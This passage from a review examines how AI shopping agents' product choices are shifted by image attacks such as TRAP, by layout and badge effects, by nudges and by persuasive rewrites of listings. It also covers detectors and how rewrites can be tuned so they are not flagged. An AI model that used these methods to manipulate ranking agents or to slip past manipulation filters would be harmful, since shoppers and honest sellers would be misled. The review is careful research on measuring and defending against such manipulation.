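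The paper's use of the term ASR makes that size harder to work out. It gives the starting images an ASR of 14% to 21%, depending on the model. This should be 0% by the study's definition, since the researchers had checked that every starting image was below the threshold. The text also describes these figures as a selection probability, so they may be average selection rates, in which case the table mixes two different quantities. Some images might also have passed the threshold by luck in a second round of trials. Elsewhere, the paper lists changes in ASR of up to +4 points when the researchers reworded the model's instructions. An ASR of 100% can't rise by 4 points, so these changes presumably also refer to something other than ASR.

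If the starting figures are average selection rates, the 100% result guarantees a shift of only about 5 points for LLaVA-1.5-34B, from 21% to at least 26%, and about 12 points for Mistral-small-3.1. The actual shifts may be much larger.

Kang and colleagues address this concern with a graph of the ASR at thresholds above one in four. They report that the ASR remains high as the threshold rises, and take this as evidence that the images do more than barely pass. This is a good check because the search had no reason to continue past one in four, so a high ASR at a threshold of 50%, for example, would mean that many images went well beyond the level they needed. But they don't state in the text how high the threshold went or what the ASR was at each level. The average selection rate before and after the manipulation would have addressed the concern more directly.

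Kang and colleagues presented a later version, covering six models, at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. In their slides, they still report an ASR of 100% and call the weakness fundamental to agents of this kind, not a bug in a particular model. However, a summary of the conference paper on the website Paper Notes gives an ASR of 99% for Mistral-small-3.2, 94% for CogVLM and 63% for GPT-4o. It also gives 51% on shopping pages, a setting much closer to what a web agent sees. The 100% therefore applies to the three original models and the original task, but not to all the results in the later study.

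The attack may have shifted GPT-4o's selections more than LLaVA's, even though GPT-4o's ASR was lower. The same summary gives GPT-4o's starting images a score of 0%. If this is a selection rate, 63 of the 100 images went from being picked in almost no trials to being picked in more than a quarter of them, an average shift of at least 16 points over all 100 images. That is over three times the minimum shift for LLaVA, where the ASR was 100%.

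When Seip and Hein tried TRAP on newer models in a mock shop, the agents picked its images in 17.6% of trials, slightly below the clean rate of 20.7%. This suggests that TRAP gave its targets no advantage there. The 17.6% isn't comparable with TRAP's earlier success rate of 100%, which is a share of images rather than trials.

### Why the chance rate cannot replace clean runs

TRAP's threshold of one in four is the chance rate for four images, and Jiang and colleagues use the chance rate for eight items as the baseline in their main experiment. A reasonable argument for this baseline is that if an agent always picks exactly one of eight items, the eight selection rates add up to 100%, so they average 12.5%. The average clean rate of randomly drawn targets will therefore be close to 12.5%, provided there are enough targets and few invalid runs.

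A particular set of targets can still have a clean rate far from that average. In Jiang and colleagues' test of altered photographs, GPT-4.1's clean rate of 11.8% was close to chance, but Qwen-2.5-VL's was 6.5%. Qwen-2.5-VL's rate rose to 25.3% with the altered photographs, a shift of 18.8 points. Measuring from the chance rate would have given a rise of 12.8 points, understating the effect by about a third.

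The problem is worse when the researcher picks the target deliberately. With five Python packages, the chance rate is 20%, but none of the six models that Li, Chen and colleagues tested picked Polars in more than 6.7% of clean runs. A manipulation that raised the rate for Polars from 0% to 15% would be quite effective, yet comparing 15% with the 20% chance rate would suggest that it had made the agent less likely to pick Polars.

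An agent can favor some targets over others even when its average clean rate matches chance. In Seip and Hein's study, the clean rate averaged 20.7%, but the rates for individual targets had a standard deviation of 14.5 points after the researchers removed the variation due to repeated sampling.

Kimi-VL's agreement with chance had a different cause, probably the model's preference for the first position. When the instructions asked only for an action and no reasoning, its clean rate was 20.1%, with no measurable variation between targets. Each target appeared first in a fifth of its runs, so a model that always picked the first product would choose every target 20% of the time and appear impartial on average, even though it ignored the products themselves.

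### What a net shift hides

If an altered photograph raises a speaker's selection rate from 20% to 35%, the other seven speakers lose 15 points between them. They might lose about 2 points each, or one close competitor might lose all 15. The selection shift is 15 points in both cases, but in the second, one seller takes the whole loss, and if that seller had the best product, some users probably end up with a worse one.

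Researchers could report every item's selection rate before and after the manipulation, which requires no extra trials because the software has already recorded the picks. Without those rates, a reader has to guess how many picks each competitor lost. Under the conditional logit, a standard statistical model of choice, every competitor loses the same proportion of its picks. Here, a speaker with a clean rate of 40% would fall to 32.5%, and one with 8% would fall to 6.5%. A photograph might instead take picks mainly from speakers that look similar, and a reader could not tell this from the target's shift.

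A net shift also combines changes in both directions. Suppose the agent sees the same 100 pages in both conditions, and the number on which it picks the target rises from 20 to 35. It may have switched to the target on 15 pages and never switched away, or switched to it on 28 pages and away from it on 13. The second pattern might mean that the photograph makes the agent more likely to pick the target for some requests and less likely for others, in which case a seller could gain more by using it selectively. The net shift could even be zero if the photograph changed many choices but equal numbers moved toward and away from the target.

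Counting these switches requires matched pages, like the repeated arrangements in ACES. It also requires a second set of clean runs, because an agent can choose differently on an identical page. Suppose an agent picks the target at random 20% of the time on every page. Between two clean sets of 100 pages, it would switch to the target on about 16 pages and away from it on about another 16. If its rate then rose to 35% on every page, the expected result would be the 28 switches towards the target and 13 away. Switches in both directions therefore aren't enough to show that the photograph made the agent less likely to choose the target on some pages. The researcher would need several runs of each page in each condition to see whether the selection rate fell on particular pages.

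## What moves an agent's choice when nobody is attacking?

A price cut, a better slot on the page or a badge from the shop can all shift an agent's choice, sometimes by more than 15 percentage points. These shifts are a useful comparison if, for example, an altered photograph raises a speaker's selection rate by 15 points. The most detailed measurements come from ACES, a mock shop in which Allouah and colleagues had agents pick one of eight products from a screenshot.

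### Picking the best of eight

Allouah and colleagues first tested whether agents built on seven models from 2024 and 2025 make easy choices correctly. In the simplest tasks, only one product matched the budget, colour or brand in the request. The OpenAI and Google models never failed these tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed only on colour, in 3.8% of trials.

In the harder tasks, all eight listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or better rated. The table shows how often each model picked one of the seven worse listings. An agent choosing at random would do so 87.5% of the time.

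| Model | Best listing 1% cheaper | Best listing 10% cheaper | Best listing rated 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Newer models mostly did better, although Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the better-rated product more often than its predecessor. The models' explanations suggest several causes for such errors. Some explanations described all eight products as identical, while others identified the best one but gave no reason for choosing another. A few gave reasons for rejecting the best product, for example that its low price was a display error or that the "standard" price was preferable.

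Missing a 1% discount costs the user almost nothing. But agents make mistakes like this without any manipulation, so researchers who test a manipulation on a task with a right answer have to subtract them from the failures they count.

### How ACES separates the influences

In the main experiment, the user states no preferences. The shop has eight categories, from staplers to washing machines, each with eight real products. For each run, the researchers shuffled the positions and randomly changed each product's price, rating and number of reviews. They also put a "Sponsored" tag on one to four listings, an "Overall Pick" badge on one of the others, and a low-stock tag on another. This gave 3,756 to 3,953 choices per model.

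Because badges were assigned at random, good products were no more likely to have one than bad products. If agents pick badged products more often, the badge must be the cause.

So many features change at once that the researchers use a statistical model, the conditional logit, to estimate how much each one contributes. It gives every product a score:

score = position effect + badge effects + *a* × ln(price) + *b* × rating + *c* × ln(number of reviews) + product constant

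The constant covers whatever stays the same about a product, such as its brand and photograph. The chance that the agent picks a product is *e* raised to the product's score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all eight products. The researchers choose the coefficients that best fit the agent's actual choices.

Converting a coefficient into percentage points takes a few steps. For Claude Sonnet 4, the coefficient for "Overall Pick" is 1.060. Adding the badge multiplies a product's term by *e* to the power of 1.060, or about 2.89, and leaves the other seven terms unchanged. The odds of selection (the chance that the agent picks the product divided by the chance that it doesn't) therefore rise by a factor of about 2.89.

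Suppose the agent picks a product 10% of the time without the badge. Its odds are 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111. With the badge they are 0.111 × 2.89 = 0.321, and turning these back into a probability gives 0.321 / 1.321, or 24.3%. The same badge does something quite different for products that start elsewhere:

| Rate without badge | Odds without badge | Odds with badge | Rate with badge | Selection shift |
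|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.321 | 24.3% | 14.3 points |
| 50% | 1.00 | 2.89 | 74.3% | 24.3 points |
| 90% | 9.00 | 26.0 | 96.3% | 6.3 points |

A study that tests mid-range products will therefore find a larger shift than one that tests very unpopular or very popular ones, even if the influence is equally strong. Comparing the factors by which the odds rise avoids this problem, provided the influence adds the same amount to every product's score, as the model assumes. But an agent might, for example, ignore the badge on a product it considers hopeless. A single coefficient would then overstate the badge's effect on weak products and understate it on others.

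### Position, badges and price

The next table converts the main estimates from August 2025. The rates for position are calculated from the published coefficients, assuming eight otherwise identical products.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best position | Top row, second column (27%) | Top left (37%) | Top row, third column (20%) |
| Worst position | Bottom left (3%) | Bottom row, third column (4%) | Bottom row, second column (6%) |
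| 10% product with "Overall Pick" | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| 10% product with "Sponsored" | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| 10% product rated 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price rise that the top row offsets | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| Price rise that "Overall Pick" offsets | 92% | 65% | 138% |

Position alone can raise a seller's selection rate by more than 30 points when customers use GPT-4.1. But the best position differs between models, so a platform can't give a seller one "top" slot that works for every agent. The low-stock tag, often used to hurry human shoppers, slightly reduced selection if it had any effect, and the effect was clear only for Gemini.

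The last two rows express each influence in terms of price, which makes the effects easy to compare. Dividing Claude's badge coefficient by the size of its price coefficient gives 1.060 / 1.623 = 0.653, and *e* to the power of 0.653 is 1.92. A product with the badge could therefore cost 92% more and keep the same chance of selection. The largest figures extrapolate beyond most of the data, because about two-thirds of the random price changes were between a 26% cut and a 35% rise, and agents rarely saw a product at double its usual price.

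Badges mattered even more when Allouah and colleagues gave the agents a plain list of product data. For a product that would otherwise be chosen 10% of the time, "Overall Pick" raised the selection rate to 58.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, 55.6% with GPT-4.1 and 72.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the list, the badge is a true-or-false field alongside the price and rating, which is probably harder to overlook than a small label in a screenshot. The "Sponsored" tag lowered the same product's rate to 1.8% with GPT-4.1, compared with 8.0% on the page.

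### Instructions and updates

Telling agents to ignore position didn't eliminate their position bias in a September 2025 study by Allouah and colleagues. The instruction was to judge products only by their descriptions, prices, ratings, reviews and tags. Without it, moving a product from the bottom row to the top multiplied its odds of being chosen by 3.5 with Claude Sonnet 4, 2.9 with GPT-4.1 and 1.9 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With it, the factors were 2.8, 2.7 and 1.5. The researchers describe the change for Claude as statistically insignificant, but the drop in its coefficient is about three times the standard error implied by their table, so the instruction probably helped a little.

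A model update can shift choices much more, as happened when the official release of Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced the preview. The preview slightly preferred the bottom row, while the official release preferred the top. Moving to the top row multiplied a product's odds of being picked by 0.93 before the update and 1.8 after it. The effect on individual products was more striking. One Fitbit watch's share of picks fell by 25 percentage points, and the most popular office lamp and toilet paper changed, although the listings stayed the same.

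A model's preferences can also drift without a new release. Between early August and late September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash's factor for the top row grew from 1.4 to 1.9, while those for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 stayed almost the same.

Allouah and colleagues revised the study in December 2025, and their later poster features Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. The main patterns are that a "Sponsored" label still makes agents less likely to choose a product, the platform's endorsement still makes them more likely to choose it, and position effects still differ between models. They also report in the revised paper that agents have become better at simple tasks with one best choice. Position bias evidently remains when several products are reasonable choices.

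### Changing only how an item looks

ACES changes a listing's content or position. For VAF, Yu and colleagues kept the text of one listing the same and changed its appearance or placement in 48 ways. They varied the background colour, text colour, typeface, text size, sharpness, the size of the item's card (the box that holds its picture and text) and its place in the order, and they moved it to other parts of the page, such as a sidebar. The five saved pages showed laptops, headphones, hotels in San Francisco, hotels near Yellowstone and news articles. Each of the four agents was asked to find the best item and had 50 trials per change.

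A coloured background raised the target's click rate by 11.7 points on average across seven colours. OpenAI's computer-use agent went from 36% to 50% with orange, and GLM-4.1v-9B went from 28% to 77% with green. But one shade of purple cut GLM's rate to 6%, and pink lowered UI-TARS's from 26% to 18%.

Larger cards also attracted clicks. Yu and colleagues report that cards at 1.2 and 1.5 times the original size did 12 and 20 points better than a card shrunk to 0.8 times. A comparison with the original card would show a smaller effect. Qwen3-VL-8B's click rate rose from 32% to 68% on the largest card, while UI-TARS clicked the shrunken card more often than the original. The evidence is weaker for size than for colour, because six of the seven background colours had a statistically significant effect at the 5% level and neither enlarged card did.

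Moving the target from first to last reduced its clicks more reliably than any other change. OpenAI's agent almost stopped choosing it, and the other three agents chose it less than half as often.

Blurring the whole card was nearly as damaging, while blurring only the product photograph usually made little difference. Qwen3-VL was an exception, as a slight blur on the photograph cut its click rate from 32% to 6%. Yu and colleagues conclude that agents depend heavily on the text when they decide what to click. A manipulation that works only through the image may therefore affect the choice less than the description does.

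Yu and colleagues also class typefaces as minor, which is true on average but can mislead about a particular agent. Helvetica raised UI-TARS's click rate from 26% to 37% and lowered Qwen3-VL's from 32% to 11%. A few typefaces passed the significance threshold that the largest card missed, but with 48 changes tested, some would probably pass by chance.

How often an agent mentions the target in its reasoning helps to explain how a change works:

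| Agent and change | Click rate, before and after | Mention rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agent, target last in the order | 36% to 1% | 65% to 15% |
| OpenAI's agent, whole card heavily blurred | 36% to 2% | 65% to 6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, photograph slightly blurred | 32% to 6% | 55% to 57% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, card 1.5 times as large | 32% to 68% | 55% to 65% |
| GLM-4.1v-9B, target moved to the page header | 28% to 14% | 41% to 92% |

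When an agent mentions and chooses the target far less often, it probably never reached the item or couldn't read it. With the blurred photograph, Qwen3-VL mentioned the target as often as before but chose something else, so the blur seems to have affected how it judged the item rather than whether it noticed it. GLM mentioned the target far more often when it was in the page header but clicked on it half as often, so noticing an item isn't enough to make an agent choose it.

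The mention rate is a limited measure because the instructions required the agent to begin each step by listing the items visible on the screen. A mention may therefore show only that the agent read the item's name. It doesn't show that the agent seriously considered the item, or that the reasons it wrote down determined its click.

A marketplace seller usually can't recolour or enlarge its own card, so most of VAF's strongest effects are available only to the platform.

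### Agents and human shoppers

Yu and colleagues, citing earlier research, point out that people also notice bright colours, large items and the top of a page, but they did not test people on their own pages. Other studies compare agents with people more directly.

*Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions by agents running on five language models with field data on human shoppers. The agents inspected more listings than people did. Like people, they were less likely to inspect listings further down, but the drop was smaller. They inspected listings in the middle least, a pattern absent from the human data. This resembles a known weakness of language models, which often make poor use of information in the middle of a long text.

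Inspecting a listing is a separate step from choosing it. Wadi and Ma found that position affected the choice mainly when models used less reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. In every model that penalized middle listings, more effort reduced the penalty. Allouah and colleagues left reasoning out of their 2025 experiments because it makes agents slow, so some of the position bias they measured may be due to its absence. The same model could therefore make a more or less biased choice for a shopper depending on a setting the shopper never sees.

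In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave people and agents the same shopping choices. Their software intercepts and edits a shop's pages before the agent reads them. Each agent had two product pages open, saw only their text, and had to put the better product in the cart. The products in each of the 50 pairs came from the same category and had similar prices and ratings. In two-thirds of trials, one product had a nudge, meaning a small change in presentation that steers a choice without removing any options. The ten nudges included a bestseller claim, a recommendation from the review site Wirecutter, and a warning that the sale was final. The 17 models made over 80,000 choices, and 30 people made 50 choices each.

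The table gives the effects in percentage points for the people and five of the models.

| | Viewed first | Higher rated | Cheaper | Nudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 |
| o3 | 13.4 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.2 | 64.7 | 30.2 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 |

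These figures measure the gap between the two products in a pair, which is twice the selection shift because whatever one product gains, the other loses. If a nudge lifts one product from 50% to 60%, the other falls to 40% and the gap is 20 points. Claude Sonnet 4's nudge effect of 37 points therefore corresponds to a selection shift of about 19 points, and the human effect of 10 points corresponds to about 5.

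Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured. Most of the models did respond to ratings far more than people did. But the claim is too strong for nudges, since nine of the 17 models responded to them less than people did. Several of those nine relied so heavily on ratings that nudges had little room to change their choices. On pairs with equal ratings and prices, GPT-5's nudge effect rose from 13 to 53 points and o3's from 8 to 48. People might also have followed nudges more on those pairs, but they saw only the original ones.

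Order effects were also stronger when ratings and prices were equal. GPT-5 and o3 remained nearly neutral, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 47-point preference for the product it viewed second. All three models reason before answering, so reasoning alone doesn't reliably prevent position bias.

Cherep and colleagues also ran a smaller test on six models with three products instead of two, and ratings influenced the models' choices even more. The highest-rated product had an advantage of 74 to 98 points, while nudges had effects of 5 to 25 points. Two-item tests may therefore overstate the effect of nudges on a page with eight speakers, at least when the speakers have different ratings.

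A large gap between agents and people can also reflect the agents' consistency. Thirty people have different tastes, which partly cancel out in an average, while 1,500 runs of one model largely repeat a single taste. An agent that always picks the slightly better-rated product will show a large effect of ratings, even if it would switch to another product for a small discount. The price comparisons in ACES are helpful for this reason. In them, a 1% price rise reduces a small-share product's picks by roughly 1.6% to 2.2%, which is close to published estimates for human shoppers choosing between brands.

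### Bias, or a sensible use of a signal?

Someone who asks for a good speaker probably wants a cheaper or better-rated one, other things being equal, so an agent that responds strongly to price and ratings may be doing what the user wants. But a green background has no bearing on how good a laptop is, and an agent that responds to it is making a mistake.

Position is harder to classify. Real shops often list relevant or popular products first, so an agent could reasonably favor products at the top of the page slightly. But this doesn't explain why GPT-4.1 prefers the first column and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third, and it can't justify paying twice as much for a product in the top row.

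The effect of badges is even harder to judge. ACES assigned badges at random, so they carried no information, but the agent had no way of knowing that. On a real site, an "Overall Pick" badge might reflect good reviews and few returns. The experiment shows that a badge makes the agent more likely to pick a product, but not whether trusting the badge is unwise.

When Allouah and colleagues told the agent that the user was price sensitive, while keeping the instruction to ignore position, the badge's coefficient for Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 0.69 to about zero. The top row's coefficient fell only from 1.04 to 0.60. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern. These agents seem to use the badge as a substitute for preferences that the user hasn't stated. Their preference for the top row looks more like a bias, because more of it remains once they know what the user wants.

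Cherep and colleagues found something similar with nudges. Telling the agent that the user distrusts expert recommendations nearly eliminated the nudge's effect, and telling it that the user values them made the agent follow the nudge almost every time. The agent obeyed the stated preference, but crudely, since a person who values expert advice would still expect the agent to notice a much better price.

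"Buy 1 Get 1 Free" is a useful test case because the offer's real value depends on the product. A second packet of cookies is nearly as good as the first, but few people need a second video projector. Yet the offer's effect was 37 points for durable goods and 42 for consumables. The agents distinguished somewhat between the two, but much of their response seems to come from the offer's wording rather than its value to the buyer.

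Strong susceptibility can even leave the user better off. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), people and older models played a game in which they chose between baskets of prizes and could pay to see what was inside. In some rounds, the game offered the basket with the most prizes as a default. With the default, people's average score rose from 161 to 175 points, and GPT-4o Mini's from 143 to 180. Four of the models finished with the same average, presumably because they accepted the default every time. They were more susceptible than the people but scored higher because the default was usually a good basket. If a seller had chosen the default, accepting it every time could have lowered their scores.

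## Does rewording a listing shift the choice?

Any seller can rewrite a description at almost no cost, but not every seller can get a badge or a larger card. The measured effects of rewording range from zero to more than 20 percentage points.

### From a nonsense string to a fluent argument

Early research used language models that recommend products from a list, not agents that browse a shop. In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) gave Llama-2 the details of ten fictitious coffee machines and asked for an affordable one. They used white-box access to build a string of mostly meaningless characters, which they added to the entry for a $199 machine. The model almost never recommended this machine before the change. In 200 runs with the string, the machine was usually the top recommendation.

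In those runs, the ten machines always appeared in the same order. When Kumar and Lakkaraju shuffled them, the string improved the target's rank in only about 40% of runs and made no difference in most of the rest. For another target, an $89 machine that usually ranked second, the string hurt about as often as it helped. Strings built on shuffled lists did much better, so the original string was partly fitted to the fixed order.

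The method worked less well in later tests. In *GEO-BENCH*, Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) built new strings for Llama-3.1-8B and tested them under different instructions from those used to build them. The 30 targets rose by about a tenth of a place on average in a ten-item list, and none reached first place. A manipulator who knew the shop's real instructions might do better.

Fluent text has been more effective. In *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) added an argument or an invented customer review to a listing and revised it according to how the model ranked the product. The target product was always the last of ten search results. With the best kind of text, it came first in 80.3% of trials, averaged over GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3. Without added text, its reported success rate was 0%.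 The result therefore applies to products that start in last place and are promoted by someone who can see the competing listings and revise the text repeatedly.

The success rate also depends on the model and the number of attempts. *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used the same procedure against GPT-4o-mini with at most five revisions. Arguments put the target first in 33% of cases, and reviews did so in 56%.

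### One rewrite in ACES

Allouah and colleagues tested a much more ordinary change, a reworded product description, on agents that look at a shop page. In each of the eight categories, a second model rewrote one product's description once, and the agents made 200 choices before the rewrite and 200 after.

The average selection shifts were 2.7 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 for GPT-4.1 and 4.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with standard errors of about 1.3 points. These averages hide large differences between products. Of the 24 combinations of category and model, 18 showed no statistically significant change. The other six were all gains:

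| Agent's model | Products with a significant gain | Average gain over all eight categories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Toilet paper (15.4 points), iPhone cover (9.0) | 2.7 points |
| GPT-4.1 | Mousepad (21.8), office lamp (16.3) | 5.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | iPhone cover (23.6), toothpaste (9.0) | 4.8 points |

If the averages give every category equal weight, these two products per model account for nearly all of the gain. The other six categories average about −0.5 points for Claude, 1.2 for GPT-4.1 and 1.0 for Gemini. Sellers can therefore expect a rewrite to have little effect most of the time and a large effect occasionally. A real effect could still be reported as "no significant change", because 200 trials per condition would often miss a 5-point gain for a product picked about 20% of the time.

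The gains can be attributed to the new descriptions because Allouah and colleagues used the same 200 random arrangements before and after. The target therefore appeared in each position as often in the second set of runs as in the first, next to the same rivals. Fresh shuffles might have put it in a favoured position more often in the second set, which would have inflated the apparent gain. Prices, ratings and photographs also stayed the same, so the only other possible explanation for a difference is the model's own randomness.

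This reasoning covers the rewrite as a whole. It doesn't identify which words helped, or whether the same wording would help another product.

### What a single sentence is worth

Tests that add one sentence at a time come closer to identifying which words affect the choice. *A Cue's Hidden Price* reports 113,472 choices between two products with the same price, rating and specifications, usually with an extra sentence in one listing. The researchers then raised the price of the product with the extra sentence until the model chose it only half the time. The table shows results for headphones with GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

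| Sentence on the target | Selection rate at equal price | Price rise it offsets |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral factual sentence | About 100% | 2.0% |
| Only a few are left in stock | 95% | 1.6% |
| A bestseller, chosen by over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% |
| Nine in ten buyers keep it (the rival's listing: one in ten returns it) | 72% | 22.3% |

When two products are otherwise identical, almost any extra sentence can break the tie. A selection rate of 95% may therefore reflect a preference so weak that a 2% price increase removes it. The last row is more striking because both listings state the same fact, yet GPT-4o would still choose the positively worded one at a price more than a fifth higher.

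Wording also matters when the claims stay the same. Twelve truthful rewrites of one product's description offset price rises of 2.3% to 8.0%. However, that test used only one pair of products, and two-item choices may overstate the effect of wording.

### Scores based on rank

Many newer studies use a ranker, a language model that reads a request and a list of products and returns the whole list in order of preference. Editing content so that it ranks higher in such lists is called generative engine optimisation (GEO), by analogy with search engine optimisation.

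For *E-GEO*, Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) took 13,746 shopping requests from a Reddit forum about durable products and paired each with ten Amazon listings. In the main test, they had a model rewrite one randomly chosen listing for each of 2,000 requests. They didn't give the model the request, because a seller wouldn't know it. The score is the listing's rank before the rewrite minus its rank afterwards, so a move from sixth to fourth scores 2.

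The simplest approach was to ask a chatbot, in one sentence, to make the description rank higher. Rewrites by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 moved descriptions up by 0.57 and 0.56 places, averaged over five rankers including those two models. Rewrites by GPT-4o-mini moved them down by 0.36 places. Bagga and colleagues also tried fifteen specific styles with GPT-4.1 as the rewriter, and eleven did worse than the one-sentence request. Advertising language moved descriptions down by 1.2 to 2.3 places, depending on the ranker.

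An automated search for better instructions improved most of these styles, but even the best instruction moved a listing up only about 0.3 places on average. A stronger rewriter given a plain request did better than GPT-4.1 given a tuned one.

Nimase and colleagues compared 15 methods on 729 targets. They showed the ranker each list in ten shuffled orders and took the target's median rank. Their main score divides the places gained by the number of places between first and last:

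rank gain = (rank before − rank after) / (number of items − 1)

A move from last to first scores 1, so on a ten-item list a score of 0.1 corresponds to a move of 0.9 places. The next table gives selected results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. The last two columns concern an automatic judge that tries to detect manipulated descriptions.

| Change to the listing | Rank gain | Target ranked first (9% when clean) | Changed listings flagged | Rank gain left after filtering |
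|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added text, chosen by repeated tests on the ranker | 0.179 | 32% | 60% | 0.074 |
| Rewrite combining several styles | 0.125 | 31% | 31% | 0.108 |
| Added quotations | 0.105 | 23% | 76% | 0.020 |
| Added statistics | 0.090 | 18% | 74% | 0.021 |
| Authoritative tone | 0.083 | 18% | 10% | 0.078 |
| Added summary for a language model | 0.079 | 24% | 18% | 0.075 |
| Optimised string (StealthRank) | 0.031 | 17% | 100% | 0.000 |

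Gains were smaller on GPT-4o-mini, where no method scored above 0.099. Strings built with access to the model's internals did worse than most rewrites by a model that had no access to the ranker.

### Why a higher rank may not mean a sale

If an agent buys only its top-ranked product, moving a listing up the ranking changes the purchase only when the listing reaches first place. Suppose a rewrite moves ten targets from ninth place to fifth. The average improvement is four places, but the agent still buys none of them. Suppose another rewrite moves three of ten targets from second place to first and leaves the other seven where they were. The average improvement is only 0.3 places, but the targets' selection rate rises by 30 percentage points.

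The same thing happens in Nimase and colleagues' results. The summary for a language model has the smallest rank gain of the rewrites in the table, but it puts the target first in 24% of cases, compared with 18% for added statistics. Subtracting the clean rate of 9% gives shifts of 15 and 9 percentage points. Nimase and colleagues also report how many targets moved into first place, which is close to this shift but ignores targets that started first and lost the position.

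Bagga and colleagues use rank because research on human shoppers links higher positions to more clicks and purchases, but they acknowledge that it is only a proxy. Rank makes more sense as a measure when a person chooses from the list than when an agent buys the first item. Even how often a product ranks first may differ from how often an agent selects it, because ranking ten products is a different task from putting one in a cart.

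Rank scores from different studies are also hard to compare. An authoritative tone helped in GEO-Bench but lowered the target's rank with all five E-GEO rankers, by 1.4 places with GPT-5. The studies used different instructions, products and models, and E-GEO told its rankers to mark down descriptions that seemed manipulative.

Nimase and colleagues scored the same manipulated texts with two procedures to see how much the evaluation alone affects the result. The average rank gain was 0.25 with the software released by the method's developers and 0.05 with the benchmark's own procedure. The procedures differed in prompt format, request wording and how they handled product order, and the researchers didn't test these differences separately. A new method could therefore seem five times as strong as an old one only because the two were evaluated differently.

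### Detecting persuasive text

Older filters flag text that is hard for a language model to predict. They catch strings of nonsense, but fluent sales copy passes easily. In GEO-Bench, every fluent method in the table produced text more predictable than the original descriptions.

Nimase and colleagues therefore asked a language model whether each description contained content meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer. With its threshold set to wrongly flag 6% of original descriptions, the model caught most of the added quotations and statistics but only 10% of the authoritative rewrites. A second filter, a list of promotional words, caught different cases, including 74% of the rewrites that combined several styles. Using both filters removed more of the gains but also flagged 10% of the originals.

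For SCI-Defense, Yu, Zeng and colleagues had a judge check listings for five persuasive devices: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, urgency, comparisons that disparage rivals, and a narrative that leads to a verdict. In practice, the judge flags a listing that uses any of these forcefully. On 1,152 texts made with Jin and colleagues' procedure, it detected 89.6% of the arguments and 96.2% of the reviews, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts.

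When manipulation is rare, a false-alarm rate of 1.2% can mean that most flagged listings are honest. If 100 of a shop's 10,000 listings contained such text, the detector would catch about 93 of them and also flag about 119 honest listings.

Yu, Zeng and colleagues compared their detector, SCI-Defense, with paraphrasing every listing or cutting each one to 500 characters. These alternatives blocked a similar share of successful manipulations, but paraphrasing pushed 4.0% of honest listings out of the top three and cutting pushed out 4.5%, compared with 0.6% for SCI-Defense.

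SCI-Defense's high detection rate applies mainly to long, forceful sales arguments. The manipulated listings had a median length of 4,444 characters, compared with 1,240 for honest ones, and a simple length check caught more than 80% of them. Shortening the added text to match the length of honest listings made it much less effective, but most of the attacks that still worked escaped detection. SCI-Defense also flagged under 1% of texts that listed every conceivable use for a product, and it caught only half of the arguments on informational web pages.

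Bagga and colleagues asked the ranker itself to flag products with questionable descriptions. They tested fourteen manipulative styles, including fake awards and hidden instructions, and found that the styles flagged most often tended to lose rank. They then searched for instructions that would raise the rank without triggering a flag. Starting from extreme superlatives, the search reduced the flag rate from 100% to below 8% on every ranker and turned a loss of 4.1 places on GPT-5 into a gain of 0.5.

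They conclude that the remaining gains come from better content, because the new instructions asked for neutral, factual prose. This is plausible, but the search rewarded any text that the ranker didn't flag, so a well-disguised false claim would have been rewarded equally. Three volunteers checked 100 rewrites from another part of the study and rated them 91 out of 100 for faithfulness to the original listings. A similar check of the rewrites designed to avoid flags would have been better evidence.

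### Where optimisation becomes manipulation

*A Cue's Hidden Price* treats a listing's wording as acceptable if it is true. A seller may therefore write that nine in ten buyers keep a product, even though that wording can offset a large price rise. The researchers stipulated that their sentences were true, but a platform would have to check, and it could not tell from the wording alone whether a plausible sentence was true.

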